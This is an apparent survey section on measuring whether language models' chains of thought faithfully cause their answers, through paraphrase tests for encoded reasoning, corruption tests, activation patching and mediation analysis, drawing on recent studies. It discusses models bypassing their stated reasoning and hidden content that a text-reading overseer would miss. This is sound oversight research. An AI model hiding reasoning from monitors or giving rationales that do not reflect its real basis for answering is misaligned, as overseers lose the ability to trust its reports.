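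The reply is convincing, but a test of meaning now needs an extra safeguard. Suppose the soprano sings a different lyric an octave lower, and the glass survives. If we treat the whole sound as constituting the meaning, changing the lyric is an intervention on the meaning, and the meaning looks like a cause. We can draw a safeguard from Woodward's writing on mental causation. He asks whether the relationship is *realization-independent*, which means that the effect stays the same when the same cause takes a different physical form. The relationship between the lyric's meaning and the shattering fails this check, because the same words sung lower would leave the glass intact.

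An older debate in the philosophy of mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also covers, involved a similar check. In its example, Gus decides to turn on the light and flips the switch. Critics said that if the physical event in his brain had been the same but had not been a decision, his finger would still have moved, so the fact that it was a decision was irrelevant. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answered that this standard would make the physical details irrelevant too, because Gus would also have flipped the switch if he had made the same decision with different physical details. Louise Antony questioned this answer, arguing that under the theory of mind they were discussing, we can't tell what the decision would have caused without those details.

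We can give a language model the same meaning in different words and watch what it does, whereas we can't run a similar test on Gus by giving him the same decision in a different physical form.

An overseer doesn't need to settle whether a model responds to what a text means or only to its tokens. It is enough if the model responds the same way to texts that people would read as meaning the same thing, and differently to texts that they would read as meaning different things. A sceptic might still say that the model responds only to tokens, because what "12" means depends partly on how people use it, which is a fact outside the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a comparable case in which a vending machine accepts a quarter because of its physical features, and would accept a good counterfeit, so it makes no difference that a mint made the coin. The machine's owner can still rely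 on it, because almost everything with a quarter's physical features is a quarter.

### The paraphrase test

In the paraphrase test, researchers reword a model's reasoning, try to keep the meaning the same, and see whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer counts in favour of the claim that the reasoning caused the answer, because a model that uses the meaning of its text should reach the same answer from different words. In most other tests, such as those that truncate the reasoning or add a mistake, an unchanged answer counts against that claim.

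Lanham and colleagues used the test to look for encoded reasoning, the possibility that a model's choice of words carries useful information that human readers can't see. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the first k sentences of a chain of thought, as in early answering.
2. Have a language model reword them without seeing the question, so that it has no incentive to steer the reasoning towards the right answer.
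3. Put the reworded opening back after the question and let the original model write the rest of its reasoning.
4. Ask for the final answer and compare the accuracy with that of the original reasoning.

They didn't simply reword whole chains, because a paraphrase that kept the stated answer would hand it straight back to the model.

When Lanham and colleagues reworded the opening of a model's written reasoning, accuracy closely matched the original on almost all of the eight question sets, however much of the reasoning they reworded. They concluded that the particular phrasing was unlikely to be the source of the accuracy gains from written reasoning.

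That conclusion rests mostly on AQuA, the set of algebra problems, because it was the only dataset on which written reasoning raised accuracy much. Where written reasoning adds only a point or two, there is almost no gain for rewording to remove.

Accuracy can also stay level while many answers change, as the LogiQA results from early answering suggest. Lanham and colleagues were asking where the gains came from, and accuracy suits that question. Counting how often individual answers change, or measuring the change in their probabilities, is a better way to test whether wording influences the answer.

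The third step also limits the test, because the model finishes the reasoning in its own words and may restore whatever the paraphrase removed. The result is good evidence that this model did not need the original wording of its opening sentences, but weaker evidence that wording had no effect anywhere in the chain.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) checked whether the paraphrase test can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Two copies of a model were given different false facts that led to the same answer. For example, one copy might learn that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test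 should give the faithful explanation a higher score, and random guessing would pick it half the time.

The paraphrase test scores explanations by how much a paraphrase changes the model's predictions. Across two models and four tasks, it selected the faithful explanation between 51% and 61% of the time, significantly better than chance in five of the eight cases. The paper calls it the most reliable of the measures compared, though its advantage over chance was small, at most 11 percentage points.

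When the paraphrase test recorded only whether the answer changed, it scored the faithful explanation higher between 3% and 28% of the time with one of the models. Two explanations often get the same score on a yes-or-no measure, and ties count as failures, which makes the result look far worse than chance. The low figures are mainly a reason to measure probabilities.

We shouldn't expect the paraphrase test to work very well here. The problem with the unfaithful explanations was their content, which paraphrasing doesn't change. If a model ignores both explanations, rewording either one won't change its answer.

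*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained to do better on another measure of faithfulness tended to do worse on the paraphrase test. The researchers inspected ten chains of thought from Gemma3-4B-It, which they had trained to do better on the test that adds mistakes. The paraphrases had generally kept the original meaning, so bad paraphrasing didn't seem to be the cause of the lower scores.

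One possible explanation is that training a model to depend more on its text makes it depend on the wording as well as the content. A model that used to bypass its text but now reads it, with some sensitivity to style, would do better on the test that adds mistakes and worse on the paraphrase test. But the change may be very small. In the example the researchers print, a question about which brake pads would stop a car fastest, the paraphrase score fell only from +0.0002 to −0.0010.

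### What a pass leaves open

Suppose we reword the reasoning about Tom's pens as "Three boxes of four give him a dozen pens, and once he hands over five he has seven." The reader, the bypasser and the checker would all still answer 7, while the style-follower might answer 2. An unchanged answer is evidence that the model isn't a style-follower, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three.

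The bypasser passes the paraphrase test because it ignores the text, so a pass means little on questions that the model can answer unaided. To show that meaning matters, researchers also need to change the content of a step while keeping the wording as similar as possible. Only the reader's answer changes in that experiment, whereas a paraphrase doesn't change the answer of the reader, the checker or the bypasser.

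A pass also depends on the quality of the paraphrase. von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare 100 original and reworded chains in each of three subjects. It judged the reasoning equivalent in 98% of science chains, 93% of maths chains and 92% of logic chains. The researchers examined the discrepancies and found that the maths and logic paraphrases sometimes lost or altered subtle points, and in those subjects one small change can ruin an argument.

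Lanham and colleagues give an example in which the paraphrase drops some of the content. The original reasoning concludes that "the only similarity between light and sound is that they are both waves" and chooses option C. The reworded version still says that both are waves, but it omits the word "only" and the choice of C. If a model gives the same answer after a paraphrase like this, it evidently didn't need the missing content, so scoring the result as a pass would overstate the evidence that the model follows the content of its reasoning.

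A paraphraser can also correct mistakes without anyone noticing. Suppose a model is asked to subtract 5 from 3 × 4. It writes "3 × 4 = 14", ignores this and answers 7. The paraphraser may change the equation to "three fours make twelve", even without seeing the question. The answer is still 7, which now agrees with the text, so the model seems to have followed the reasoning it ignored.

A paraphraser can do some of the reasoning itself. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 paraphrased questions. One question mentioned someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3", so the paraphraser had already done a subtraction that was part of the problem. Of the 400 paraphrases, 13 (3.25%) had a different set of numbers from the original. Comparing numbers is a useful check, but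 it would miss a paraphrase that changed "gives away 5" to "receives 5".

Finally, some patterns in the wording may survive paraphrasing. A paraphraser that works sentence by sentence will usually keep the order of the points and the approximate length. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* uses paraphrases with about the same number of words as the original. This is a sensible control, since a change in the answer might otherwise be due to length, but it also prevents the test from detecting any influence that length has. Several paraphrases that differ from one another in length and structure would cover more possibilities.

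### Why a failure need not mean hidden content

Chance alone can change a model's answer after its reasoning is paraphrased, so a changed answer is not enough to show that the original wording contained a hidden message. Suppose a model answers 7 with a probability of 70% and 2 with a probability of 30%, whatever the wording. Two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even if nobody edits the text. Researchers should therefore compare how often the answer changes after paraphrasing with how often it changes between repeated runs from the original text.

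The paraphraser may also have changed the meaning. If it corrects "3 × 4 = 14. 14 − 5 = 9" to "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7", the reader's answer changes from 9 to 7. The reader then fails the test, even though it followed the text as a faithful model should.

Wording can also affect a model's answer without carrying hidden content. The style-follower fails the test because short lines of sums, which anyone can see, prompt it to calculate carefully. A real model might handle "12 − 5" better than "a dozen less five" because its training contained far more sums in digits. It might also do worse on a paraphrase because the text is unlike its own writing, in which case the paraphrase is an off-policy edit.

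When von Recum and colleagues reworded all the reasoning a model had written so far, its accuracy fell and it expressed less doubt as it continued. A phrase such as "Wait, is that right?" may prompt a model to check its work. Researchers partly decide whether such a phrase counts as wording or content. A paraphraser that keeps only the steps of an argument will treat it as mere wording, but an overseer can see the phrase and would consider it a meaningful part of how the model reached its answer.

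Researchers can separate some of these explanations by restoring one feature at a time. If they put the digits back into a reworded passage and the original answer returns, the notation probably mattered. They can do the same with the phrases of doubt or the line breaks. If paraphrases that people judge accurate keep failing to produce the original answer, and only the exact original words do, hidden content becomes more plausible. Even then, the model may just be sensitive to small changes in its text, as it would be if it had no strong preference between two answers.

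## Corruption tests and dependence on what a step says

A corruption test changes the content of a reasoning step, usually by making the step wrong, and checks whether the answer changes with it. It comes closer than the other usual tests, such as paraphrasing, which changes only a step's wording, to measuring whether a model's answer depends on what its reasoning means.

### Adding a mistake

Lanham and colleagues ran a version of the test in four steps:

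1. Pick one sentence of a chain of thought and have a language model write a mistaken version of it.
2. Put the mistaken sentence in place of the original and delete everything after it.
3. Let the original model continue reasoning from there.
4. Ask for the single most likely answer and compare it with the answer after the original chain.

Lanham and colleagues scored the results as they did for early answering, so a higher score means more answers changed. The score was 0.52 on AQuA's algebra problems, 0.31 on LogiQA, 0.07 on ARC Easy, and between 0.11 and 0.23 on the other five question sets. The sets ranked in almost the same order as in the early answering test. Lanham and colleagues infer that if a mistake changes the answer, the model is probably not ignoring its reasoning.

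All eight scores are 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the early answering scores. One reason may be that a mistake can mislead a model, whereas a cut only removes text. But the model also wrote a new ending each time, so chance alone would have changed some answers. To control for this, one could keep the original sentence, let the model write a new ending and count how often the answer changes.

Some of the edits may also have been too weak. Lanham and colleagues estimate that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to 20% of the edits may not have contained one.

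### Continuing or answering at once

After inserting a mistake into the reasoning, a researcher can let the model keep writing or make it answer immediately. If the model keeps writing, its answer can reflect any correction it makes in the text, whereas a model that has to answer immediately can only correct the mistake internally.

Kang and colleagues got very different results in their addition experiments on GPT-OSS-20B depending on whether they measured the next result or the final answer. When they changed a number in one step and recorded only the next result, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time, averaged over the steps they tested. When they let the model finish its reasoning, it carried the error through to the final answer in only 3.3% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. The figure was 11.7% when a language model labelled all 3,072 continuations. In 73.3% of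 the hand-labelled continuations, the model openly corrected the error, for example by writing "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212".

Jia and Mu prefer to let the model continue, because asking for the answer in a new turn could let it solve the problem again from the question. This concern is reasonable, but a model that keeps writing can also do that, and has more room to. In their experiment, Gemma-2-9B recovered from nearly all the errors they planted in easy maths problems.

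Researchers can read continuations, which could in principle help them distinguish a checker, which might write a correction, from a bypasser, which might carry on as if nothing had happened. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that avoided a wrong answer into those that ignored the error and those that corrected it. The share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four sets of instructions. Two human annotators were more consistent, agreeing with each other on 97.4% of 500 continuations. However, they could judge only the written text, and a checker might recompute the answer without writing that down.

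### Why a changed answer is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher changes the first calculation about Tom's pens to "3 × 4 = 13" and deletes the second. In another experiment, she puts the same error in a chatty paragraph. The four imaginary models would answer as follows.

| Model | "3 × 4 = 13", answer at once | "3 × 4 = 13", keep writing | Chatty paragraph with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 8 | Writes "13 − 5 = 8", answers 8 | 8 |
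| Bypasser | 7 | Answers 7, whatever it writes | 7 |
| Checker | 7 | May correct the product, answers 7 | 7 |
| Style-follower | 7 | 7 | Possibly 2 |

In the last column, both the reader and the style-follower may change their answers. If the researcher counts only changes, she will conclude that both models depend on the stated product, although the style-follower reacted only to the layout. A real model might also change its answer because the edit confused it, or because it had no firm answer to begin with.

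Corruption tests sometimes count an answer as changed when it hasn't. Jia and Mu asked their annotators to check 35 continuations on hard reasoning problems. A simple rule had labelled all 35 as following the error because the final answer looked wrong. The annotators decided that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them. The scoring had failed to recognise right answers given as words or option letters.

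The opposite mistake is also possible, because multiple-choice options can hide the effect of an edit. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculates that 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the researchers change 24% to 20%, the model follows the mistake and gets 6%, which isn't among the options, so it chooses 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but the closest option here was 7.2%. If the model had chosen that, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer, even though the model had used the mistaken number to calculate 6%.

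### Edits with a predicted answer

In a stronger test, the experimenter works out in advance which answer the edited text implies. If the step in the problem about Tom's pens is changed to "3 × 4 = 13", the answer should be 8, because 13 − 5 = 8. An answer of 2 would count as a disruption, not a success.

Predicting the specific new answer can make the test much more informative. Suppose a reader would answer 8 in 95% of trials. A model that the edit only confuses would change its answer in 30% of trials and spread its new answers evenly over ten numbers, so it would answer 8 in only 3%. By Bayes' rule, seeing the answer change multiplies the odds that the model is a reader by about 3 (95/30), while seeing it change to 8 multiplies them by about 32 (95/3). On a yes-or-no question there is only one other answer, so predicting it adds nothing. Repeating the test with several different products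 would also measure specificity.

The predicted answer shouldn't appear in the edited text, or the model could copy it without following the reasoning. One of Jia and Mu's edits had the form "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". If a model then chooses B, the text has influenced it, but we learn little about whether it uses the steps. The edit "3 × 4 = 13" avoids this problem because the model has to do the subtraction to reach 8.

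The edit also has to change something the answer depends on. On multistep arithmetic problems, Jia and Mu's altered numbers led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while edits to words did so only 18.6% of the time. On problems about counting objects, altering numbers led to a wrong answer less often than editing words, by 8 percentage points. Jia and Mu suggest that the altered numbers were irrelevant to those problems and that the model ignored them.

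In arithmetic, the right answer after an edit is easy to compute. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, use a program to recompute it after each edit, and they add placebo edits that should change nothing.

### Breaking the Chain

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open models on four tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into a verdict. They chose such tasks because ordinary prose seldom implies one exact answer. The model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false, and the weights of the items determine the score. It checks a claim by answering up to seven yes-or-no questions that together settle the verdict. It also tests statements against a table by writing a query, and predicts the output of a short program by writing out the value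 of each variable as the program runs.

The researchers edited the structure, gave it back to the model with the original input and asked for a new verdict. For three of the models, the table shows how often the verdicts agreed with the model's own structures and then with the edited ones.

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Table queries | Program output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 63% → 71% | 72% → 41% | 28% → 49% | 55% → 35% |
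| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% → 77% | 81% → 74% | 47% → 64% | 60% → 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% → 83% | 45% → 12% | 66% → 77% | 74% → 17% |

Somov and colleagues focus on how often a model was consistent both before and after the edit. Averaged over the twelve models, this share was lower than the share consistent before the edit by about 18 percentage points for chemistry grading, 24 each for fact-checking and program output, and 7 for table queries. They conclude that the structures influence models as context, but that models don't reliably base their answers on them.

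That measure exaggerates the problem. The share of cases that pass both checks cannot exceed the share that pass one of them, so random slips would produce a gap even in a model that otherwise always followed the structure. On table queries, all twelve models agreed with the edited structure at least as often as with their own.

The evidence is much better for fact-checking and program output, where agreement itself fell sharply in several models. A model may not need the structure for these tasks. In fact-checking, the models averaged 82% accuracy without writing a checklist. A model that is good at code can work out the output from the program, which may be why Qwen3-235B agreed with the edited trace only 17% of the time. By contrast, in chemistry grading, where the models averaged 27% accuracy without a rubric, the strongest models followed the edited rubric about as often as their own.

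**Corrections and new errors.** Some edits put an error into a correct structure, while others corrected a structure that the model had got wrong. On most tasks, models followed the new errors more often than the corrections. Somov and colleagues infer that disrupting an answer is easier than repairing one. But the corrections all came from cases that the model had already failed, which were probably harder. Corrections are also a poor test of dependence because they lead to the true answer, which a model that can solve the problem without using the structure will reach anyway. An added error leads to an answer that conflicts with the original problem, so a model that gives that answer has probably used the edited text.

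**Handing the rule to a tool.** In another experiment, the model had to pass the structure to an external program, which applied the rule and computed the verdict. The gap fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. For program output, however, they say the tool blocked a shortcut that the models had been using. The experiment can't show which explanation is right for a given task, because the tool both saves the model from applying the rule and forces the verdict to depend on whatever structure the model passes on. Even a model that would otherwise bypass the structure would get a perfect score if it copied the edited structure into the tool.

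### How activation patching works

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and use activation patching, which replaces some of the network's internal states with states from another run. *Interchange intervention* is the more general term, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it for any causal model with inputs and outputs.

For Tom's pens, the procedure might go like this:

1. Give the model a different problem, in which Tom has 4 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 6. The model writes "4 × 4 = 16. 16 − 6 = 10". Save its internal states at the token "16", at one chosen layer. This is the *donor* run.
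2. Run the model on the original problem as far as "3 × 4 = 12".
3. At the token "12", overwrite the states at the same layer with the saved ones. The visible text still contains 12.
4. Let the model continue, and record its answer.

If the model takes the number of pens from the patched states and does the subtraction in its own problem, it will answer 16 − 5 = 11. It will answer 10 if the patch carries over the donor's final answer, and 7 if the patch has no effect.

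*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) uses a target of this kind to study models that process images as well as text. In one example, the original problem goes from 2 to 5 by adding 3, while the donor run passes through 12 and ends at 11. The target is 12 + 3 = 15, which neither run would produce by itself. The experiment didn't find the predicted effect, but its design would have distinguished that effect from copying.

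In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) took models solving small systems of equations, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", and replaced some of their activations with activations from another run. Replacing activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to the one from that other run, while replacing them in the question had little effect. The text of the reasoning stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the models did not draw on the question once the reasoning was written.

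They also found that the answer depended mainly on the last part of the reasoning, but their scoring contributes to this result. In their example, the original problem is A = 2 + B with B = 4, and the donor problem is A = 1 + B with B = 6. A model that used only the patched value of B would answer 2 + 6 = 8, but they counted only the donor's answer, 7, as a success. A patch at the last equation can supply both of the donor's numbers, so it is more likely to produce 7.

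Patching can change more than the value a researcher is interested in, because the states at one token also contain other information. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out noise from this. *Causal Abstraction* describes a possible remedy, which is to translate the states into new variables, swap only the relevant one and translate them back. The researcher has to find the right translation for this to work.

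### Text edits and patches on the same questions

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text editing with activation patching. They gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented words, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each fact had the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts from one word to another, writing down the word it reached at each step.

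For each step, the researchers prepared a second list with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different word. They made sure the original list contained the facts needed to continue from that word, so every intervention had a known target. They either replaced the word in the model's text or patched in the states from a run on the changed list. In both cases, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning itself.

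| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answers that changed to the target |
|---|---|
| Edit the word in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the question | 83% |
| Patch the written step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The difference between 76.9% and 11.3% is strong evidence that the content of the written steps usually affected the answer. A patch that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to produce one particular invented word. Most patches at random positions did not produce the target, so the location also mattered.

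When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text editing and patching on the same cases, text editing scored 11.4 percentage points higher. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the target, and in 14 only the patch did. They conclude that text editing "overstates" causal faithfulness and advise researchers to treat its scores as upper bounds.

### Does text editing overstate dependence?

Part of their reasoning is that after a text edit, the model may simply be re-reading its altered transcript. But a model that bases its answer on what it re-reads does depend on the text. If the written step is the supposed cause, editing it is the direct way to intervene, and 88.2% is the relevant figure for these questions.

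A patch changes fewer layers than a text edit does. After a text edit, the network computes every layer at that position from the new word. A patch at layer 8 changes that layer and those above it, but the layers below still contain states computed from the original word. Later tokens can use those states, so the original word can still affect the answer. This may account for some of the 11.4 points.

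There is also direct evidence that patching misses some real dependence. The model had no source for the answer except the facts in the question, so its correct answers must have depended on them nearly all the time. Yet patching one of those facts scored only 83%, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat as the most that a patch could achieve. Some of the missing 17 points probably come from ordinary mistakes, since the model gave a correct and properly formatted response to only 224 of the 250 original questions. But text edits scored higher than 83%, so that figure can't be the limit on how much the answer depends on the text.

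A more mundane problem is that the invented words had different numbers of tokens. When the original word and its replacement differed in token count, the patch covered only part of the word, whereas the text edit always inserted all of it.

Still, the researchers' interpretation could be partly right. A model might work out the answer from the list of facts before writing anything, then follow its text if the two disagree. Editing the text would then change the answer even though the original text had not caused the original answer. A patch would be less likely to change the answer, because the visible text would still agree with what the model had worked out. The gap between the methods was 20.2 points on two-link questions and 6.6 points on six-link questions, which fits this explanation because the model is more likely to solve a two-link question internally. Confirming it would require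 finding the internal answer and showing that the model was using it in the unedited run.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments on addition, editing the text gives a lower figure than patching the network. At the step where GPT-OSS-20B seldom followed a digit changed in the text, it mostly followed the same change when they patched it into the middle layers, from about layer 5 to layer 19. They suggest that the early layers detect the error and lead the model to rely on something else, and that a patch in the middle layers arrives too late for this to happen.

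The two studies may disagree because errors are easier to notice in one task than in the other. In the addition problems, the altered number doesn't match the result written just before it, as in "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30". A model would have to go back to the list of facts to notice a wrong word in a series of links. If so, a text edit will tend to give a lower figure than a patch when the model can easily spot the error, and a higher one when it can't. Neither method gives an upper bound in general.

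### When ignoring a planted error is good reasoning

A corruption test can count a model as not using its written reasoning when the model corrects the inserted error. A careful person who found "3 × 4 = 13" in their notes would also correct it, and they would still be using their notes.

*Project Ariadne* counts a violation of faithfulness whenever a strong enough contradiction in the reasoning leaves the answer nearly unchanged. In an audit of 30 chains of thought, the violation rate was 96% for science questions and 20% for maths. In one case, the researcher planted a denial that humans cause global warming, and the model still gave essentially its original answer. *Project Ariadne* reports that, in later steps, models often identify the contradiction and return to their original view. It calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness.

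This conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that writes that the planted premise is false and then answers accordingly may be giving an accurate account of how it reached the answer. Kang and colleagues instead count it as reasoning when the model openly corrects the error or follows it through to a wrong answer. They count it as justification when the model silently overrides the error or invents an extra step to get back to the right answer (after a planted 500, one continuation read "252 + 500 − 325"). By their standard, 23.3% of the 60 labelled continuations were justification. *Project Ariadne*'s rule would treat nearly all 60 as violations, because only 3.3% ended with the wrong answer that the error implied.

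Kang and colleagues add that even an explicit correction is ambiguous. The model may have checked the sum, or it may already have had the final answer and detected that the text no longer led to it.

Training models to reason may make planted errors less informative about whether they use their reasoning. In Jia and Mu's experiments, errors planted in the reasoning on exam questions led to a wrong answer 62.8% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.7% of the time for a DeepSeek model trained on reasoning. Jia and Mu selected the DeepSeek chains differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The DeepSeek model may have learned to check its reasoning, which seems more likely than that training on reasoning made it stop using it.

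One response is to tell the model that the edited text is authoritative. Somov and colleagues did this with instructions that ranked the structure above common sense. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of cases consistent both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to prefer responses that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73%, while the fact-checking figure was 29%. Even where such methods work, they change what the test measures, because a model can learn to follow edited text without its unedited reasoning becoming a better guide to how it answers.

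A better approach is to change the text without introducing an error. Suppose we ask a model to pick any whole number from 1 to 20 and double it. It writes "I'll pick 6", and we change this to "I'll pick 9". The reader answers 18. The checker does too, because nothing in the edited text is false or inconsistent with the question, so it has no reason to recompute. A bypasser that had internally settled on 6 answers 12. On this kind of question, a text edit can therefore distinguish the checker from the bypasser, which it couldn't do with Tom's pens. The method works only when a question allows more than one acceptable answer, but this is true of many decisions that overseers care about, such as which of several acceptable suppliers an AI system should pay.

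## Influences that pass through the reasoning and around it

Suppose a user asks an AI system which of two suppliers to use, and adds that a colleague likes the second one. The remark might lead the system to write reasoning that favours the second supplier, and that reasoning might then determine the system's choice. The remark could also influence the choice directly, whatever the system writes. *Mediation analysis* is a set of methods for measuring how much of an influence takes each route. Here the written reasoning is the *mediator*, the variable that may carry the influence from the remark to the choice.

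Truncation, corruption and paraphrase tests begin by editing the reasoning. Mediation analysis begins by changing the prompt, so it can also detect influences on what the model writes.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect the hiring decision indirectly, by affecting their qualifications, but it may also affect the decision directly. Discrimination cases depend on the direct effect. One US court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same".

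For a language model, the change might be a *hint*, a line in the prompt that favours one answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". Let h be the prompt with the hint and 0 the same prompt without it. R_h is the reasoning the model writes with the hint, and R_0 is the reasoning it writes without. Let p(x, r) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and reasoning r. Then:

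Total effect = E[p(h, R_h)] − E[p(0, R_0)]

Natural direct effect = E[p(h, R_0)] − E[p(0, R_0)]

Natural indirect effect = E[p(0, R_h)] − E[p(0, R_0)]

E stands for the average over all the reasoning the model might write. To measure the direct effect, we add the hint but keep the reasoning the model would have written without it. To measure the indirect effect, we leave the hint out but use the reasoning the model would have written with it.

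These effects are called "natural" because the reasoning is always something the model would write under one of the two prompts. To measure a *controlled* direct effect, the experimenter instead fixes the reasoning at a text of their choice. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when he is given the drug. If we fix his aspirin at a normal dose, the drug cures him, so it has a controlled direct effect. Its natural direct effect is zero, because he would take no aspirin without the drug. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator can't stop the treatment from acting directly.

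### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with these probabilities:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, and the total effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.35. The other 0.05 is an interaction:

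0.60 − 0.30 − 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.05

Adding the hint raises the probability by 0.10 when the reasoning was written without it, but by 0.15 when the reasoning already favours the hinted answer. Perhaps a weak argument affects the model's answer more when the prompt supports the same conclusion. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the extra 0.05 the "mediated interactive effect".

Some authors include the interaction in the indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect with the treatment (here, the hint) present throughout. This gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and the direct and indirect effects then add up to the total. The earlier figure of 0.25 is the influence that would remain if the hint could act only through the reasoning, while 0.30 is the influence that would disappear if the reasoning stopped responding to the hint. The share of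 the influence that goes through the text is therefore 62.5% or 75%, depending on the definition, and researchers who report such a share should state which definition they used.

An interaction can account for the whole effect. Suppose the prompt about Tom's pens includes a note that the answer is 9, and each model responds to the note by writing "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 3 = 9".

| Model | No note, original sums | Note, original sums | No note, sums giving 9 | Note, sums giving 9 |
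|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Bypasser | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Checker | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The note influences the reader only indirectly and the bypasser only directly. The table assumes that the checker normally detects that Tom gave away 5 pens rather than 3, but is less likely to reject the sums when the note agrees with them. The note's direct and indirect effects on the checker are then both zero, although the note changes the checker's answer from 7 to 9. The style-follower would answer 7 in every column because the layout stays the same.

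### Running both versions

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. We can't observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated, because we would have to treat him to find out. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains that researchers need a "cross-world" assumption to estimate natural effects without assuming a particular statistical model. Roughly, the assumption is that the amount of aspirin a patient would take under one treatment is unrelated to how he would respond to a given amount under the other. This could easily be false, since a patient's general health might affect both.

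With a language model, an experimenter can run both versions and mix them:

1. Have the model write reasoning for the prompt with the hint, and separately for the prompt without it.
2. Place each piece of reasoning under each prompt.
3. Record the probability of the hinted answer in all four combinations.
4. Repeat this with new samples and other questions, and average the results.

The cross-world assumption holds here for any given question, because the prompt and the reasoning together determine the answer's probabilities, with no other factor comparable to the patient's health.

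The mixed cases can still pair a prompt with reasoning that doesn't fit it. If the reasoning says "the professor suggests B" but the prompt mentions no professor, the model may react to the mismatch. Reasoning that never mentions the hint largely avoids this problem.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as going through the reasoning. When a model writes with a hint in its prompt, its internal states at each token of the reasoning can contain information about the hint that isn't in the words. Placing the same words under a prompt without the hint makes the network recompute those states, so the information disappears, and any influence it had counts as direct. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) intervenes on the internal states instead. Its *CoT Mediation Index* compares the drop Δ from intervening at the reasoning tokens with the drop from intervening at control positions:

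CMI = (Δ_reasoning − Δ_control) / (Δ_reasoning + Δ_control)

The index is zero if the result is negative or both drops are tiny. A high score means the states at the reasoning tokens matter, but those states may carry an influence that nobody could find by reading the text. An overseer who has only the text needs the version that transfers only the words.

### Changing the question or the instruction

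Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, made an early attempt to apply mediation analysis to the written reasoning of twelve models. They changed the question instead of adding a hint. GPT-4 rewrote the questions, for example replacing Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", and the researchers removed poor rewrites by hand. They measured the indirect effect as the drop in accuracy when a model sees the original question with the reasoning for the altered one, and the direct effect as the drop when it sees the altered question with the original reasoning.

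| Model and task | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K (school maths) | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT, causal understanding | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4, causal understanding | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use their reasoning steps. However, accuracy can't fall below zero, so ChatGPT's indirect effect on school maths could not have been more than about 70 points. Its accuracy fell by 56.3 points, or about four-fifths, which is strong dependence on the text. GPT-4's smaller fall is also ambiguous, because the researchers found that it treated the swapped-in steps as incorrect and went on to write correct ones, as a checker might.

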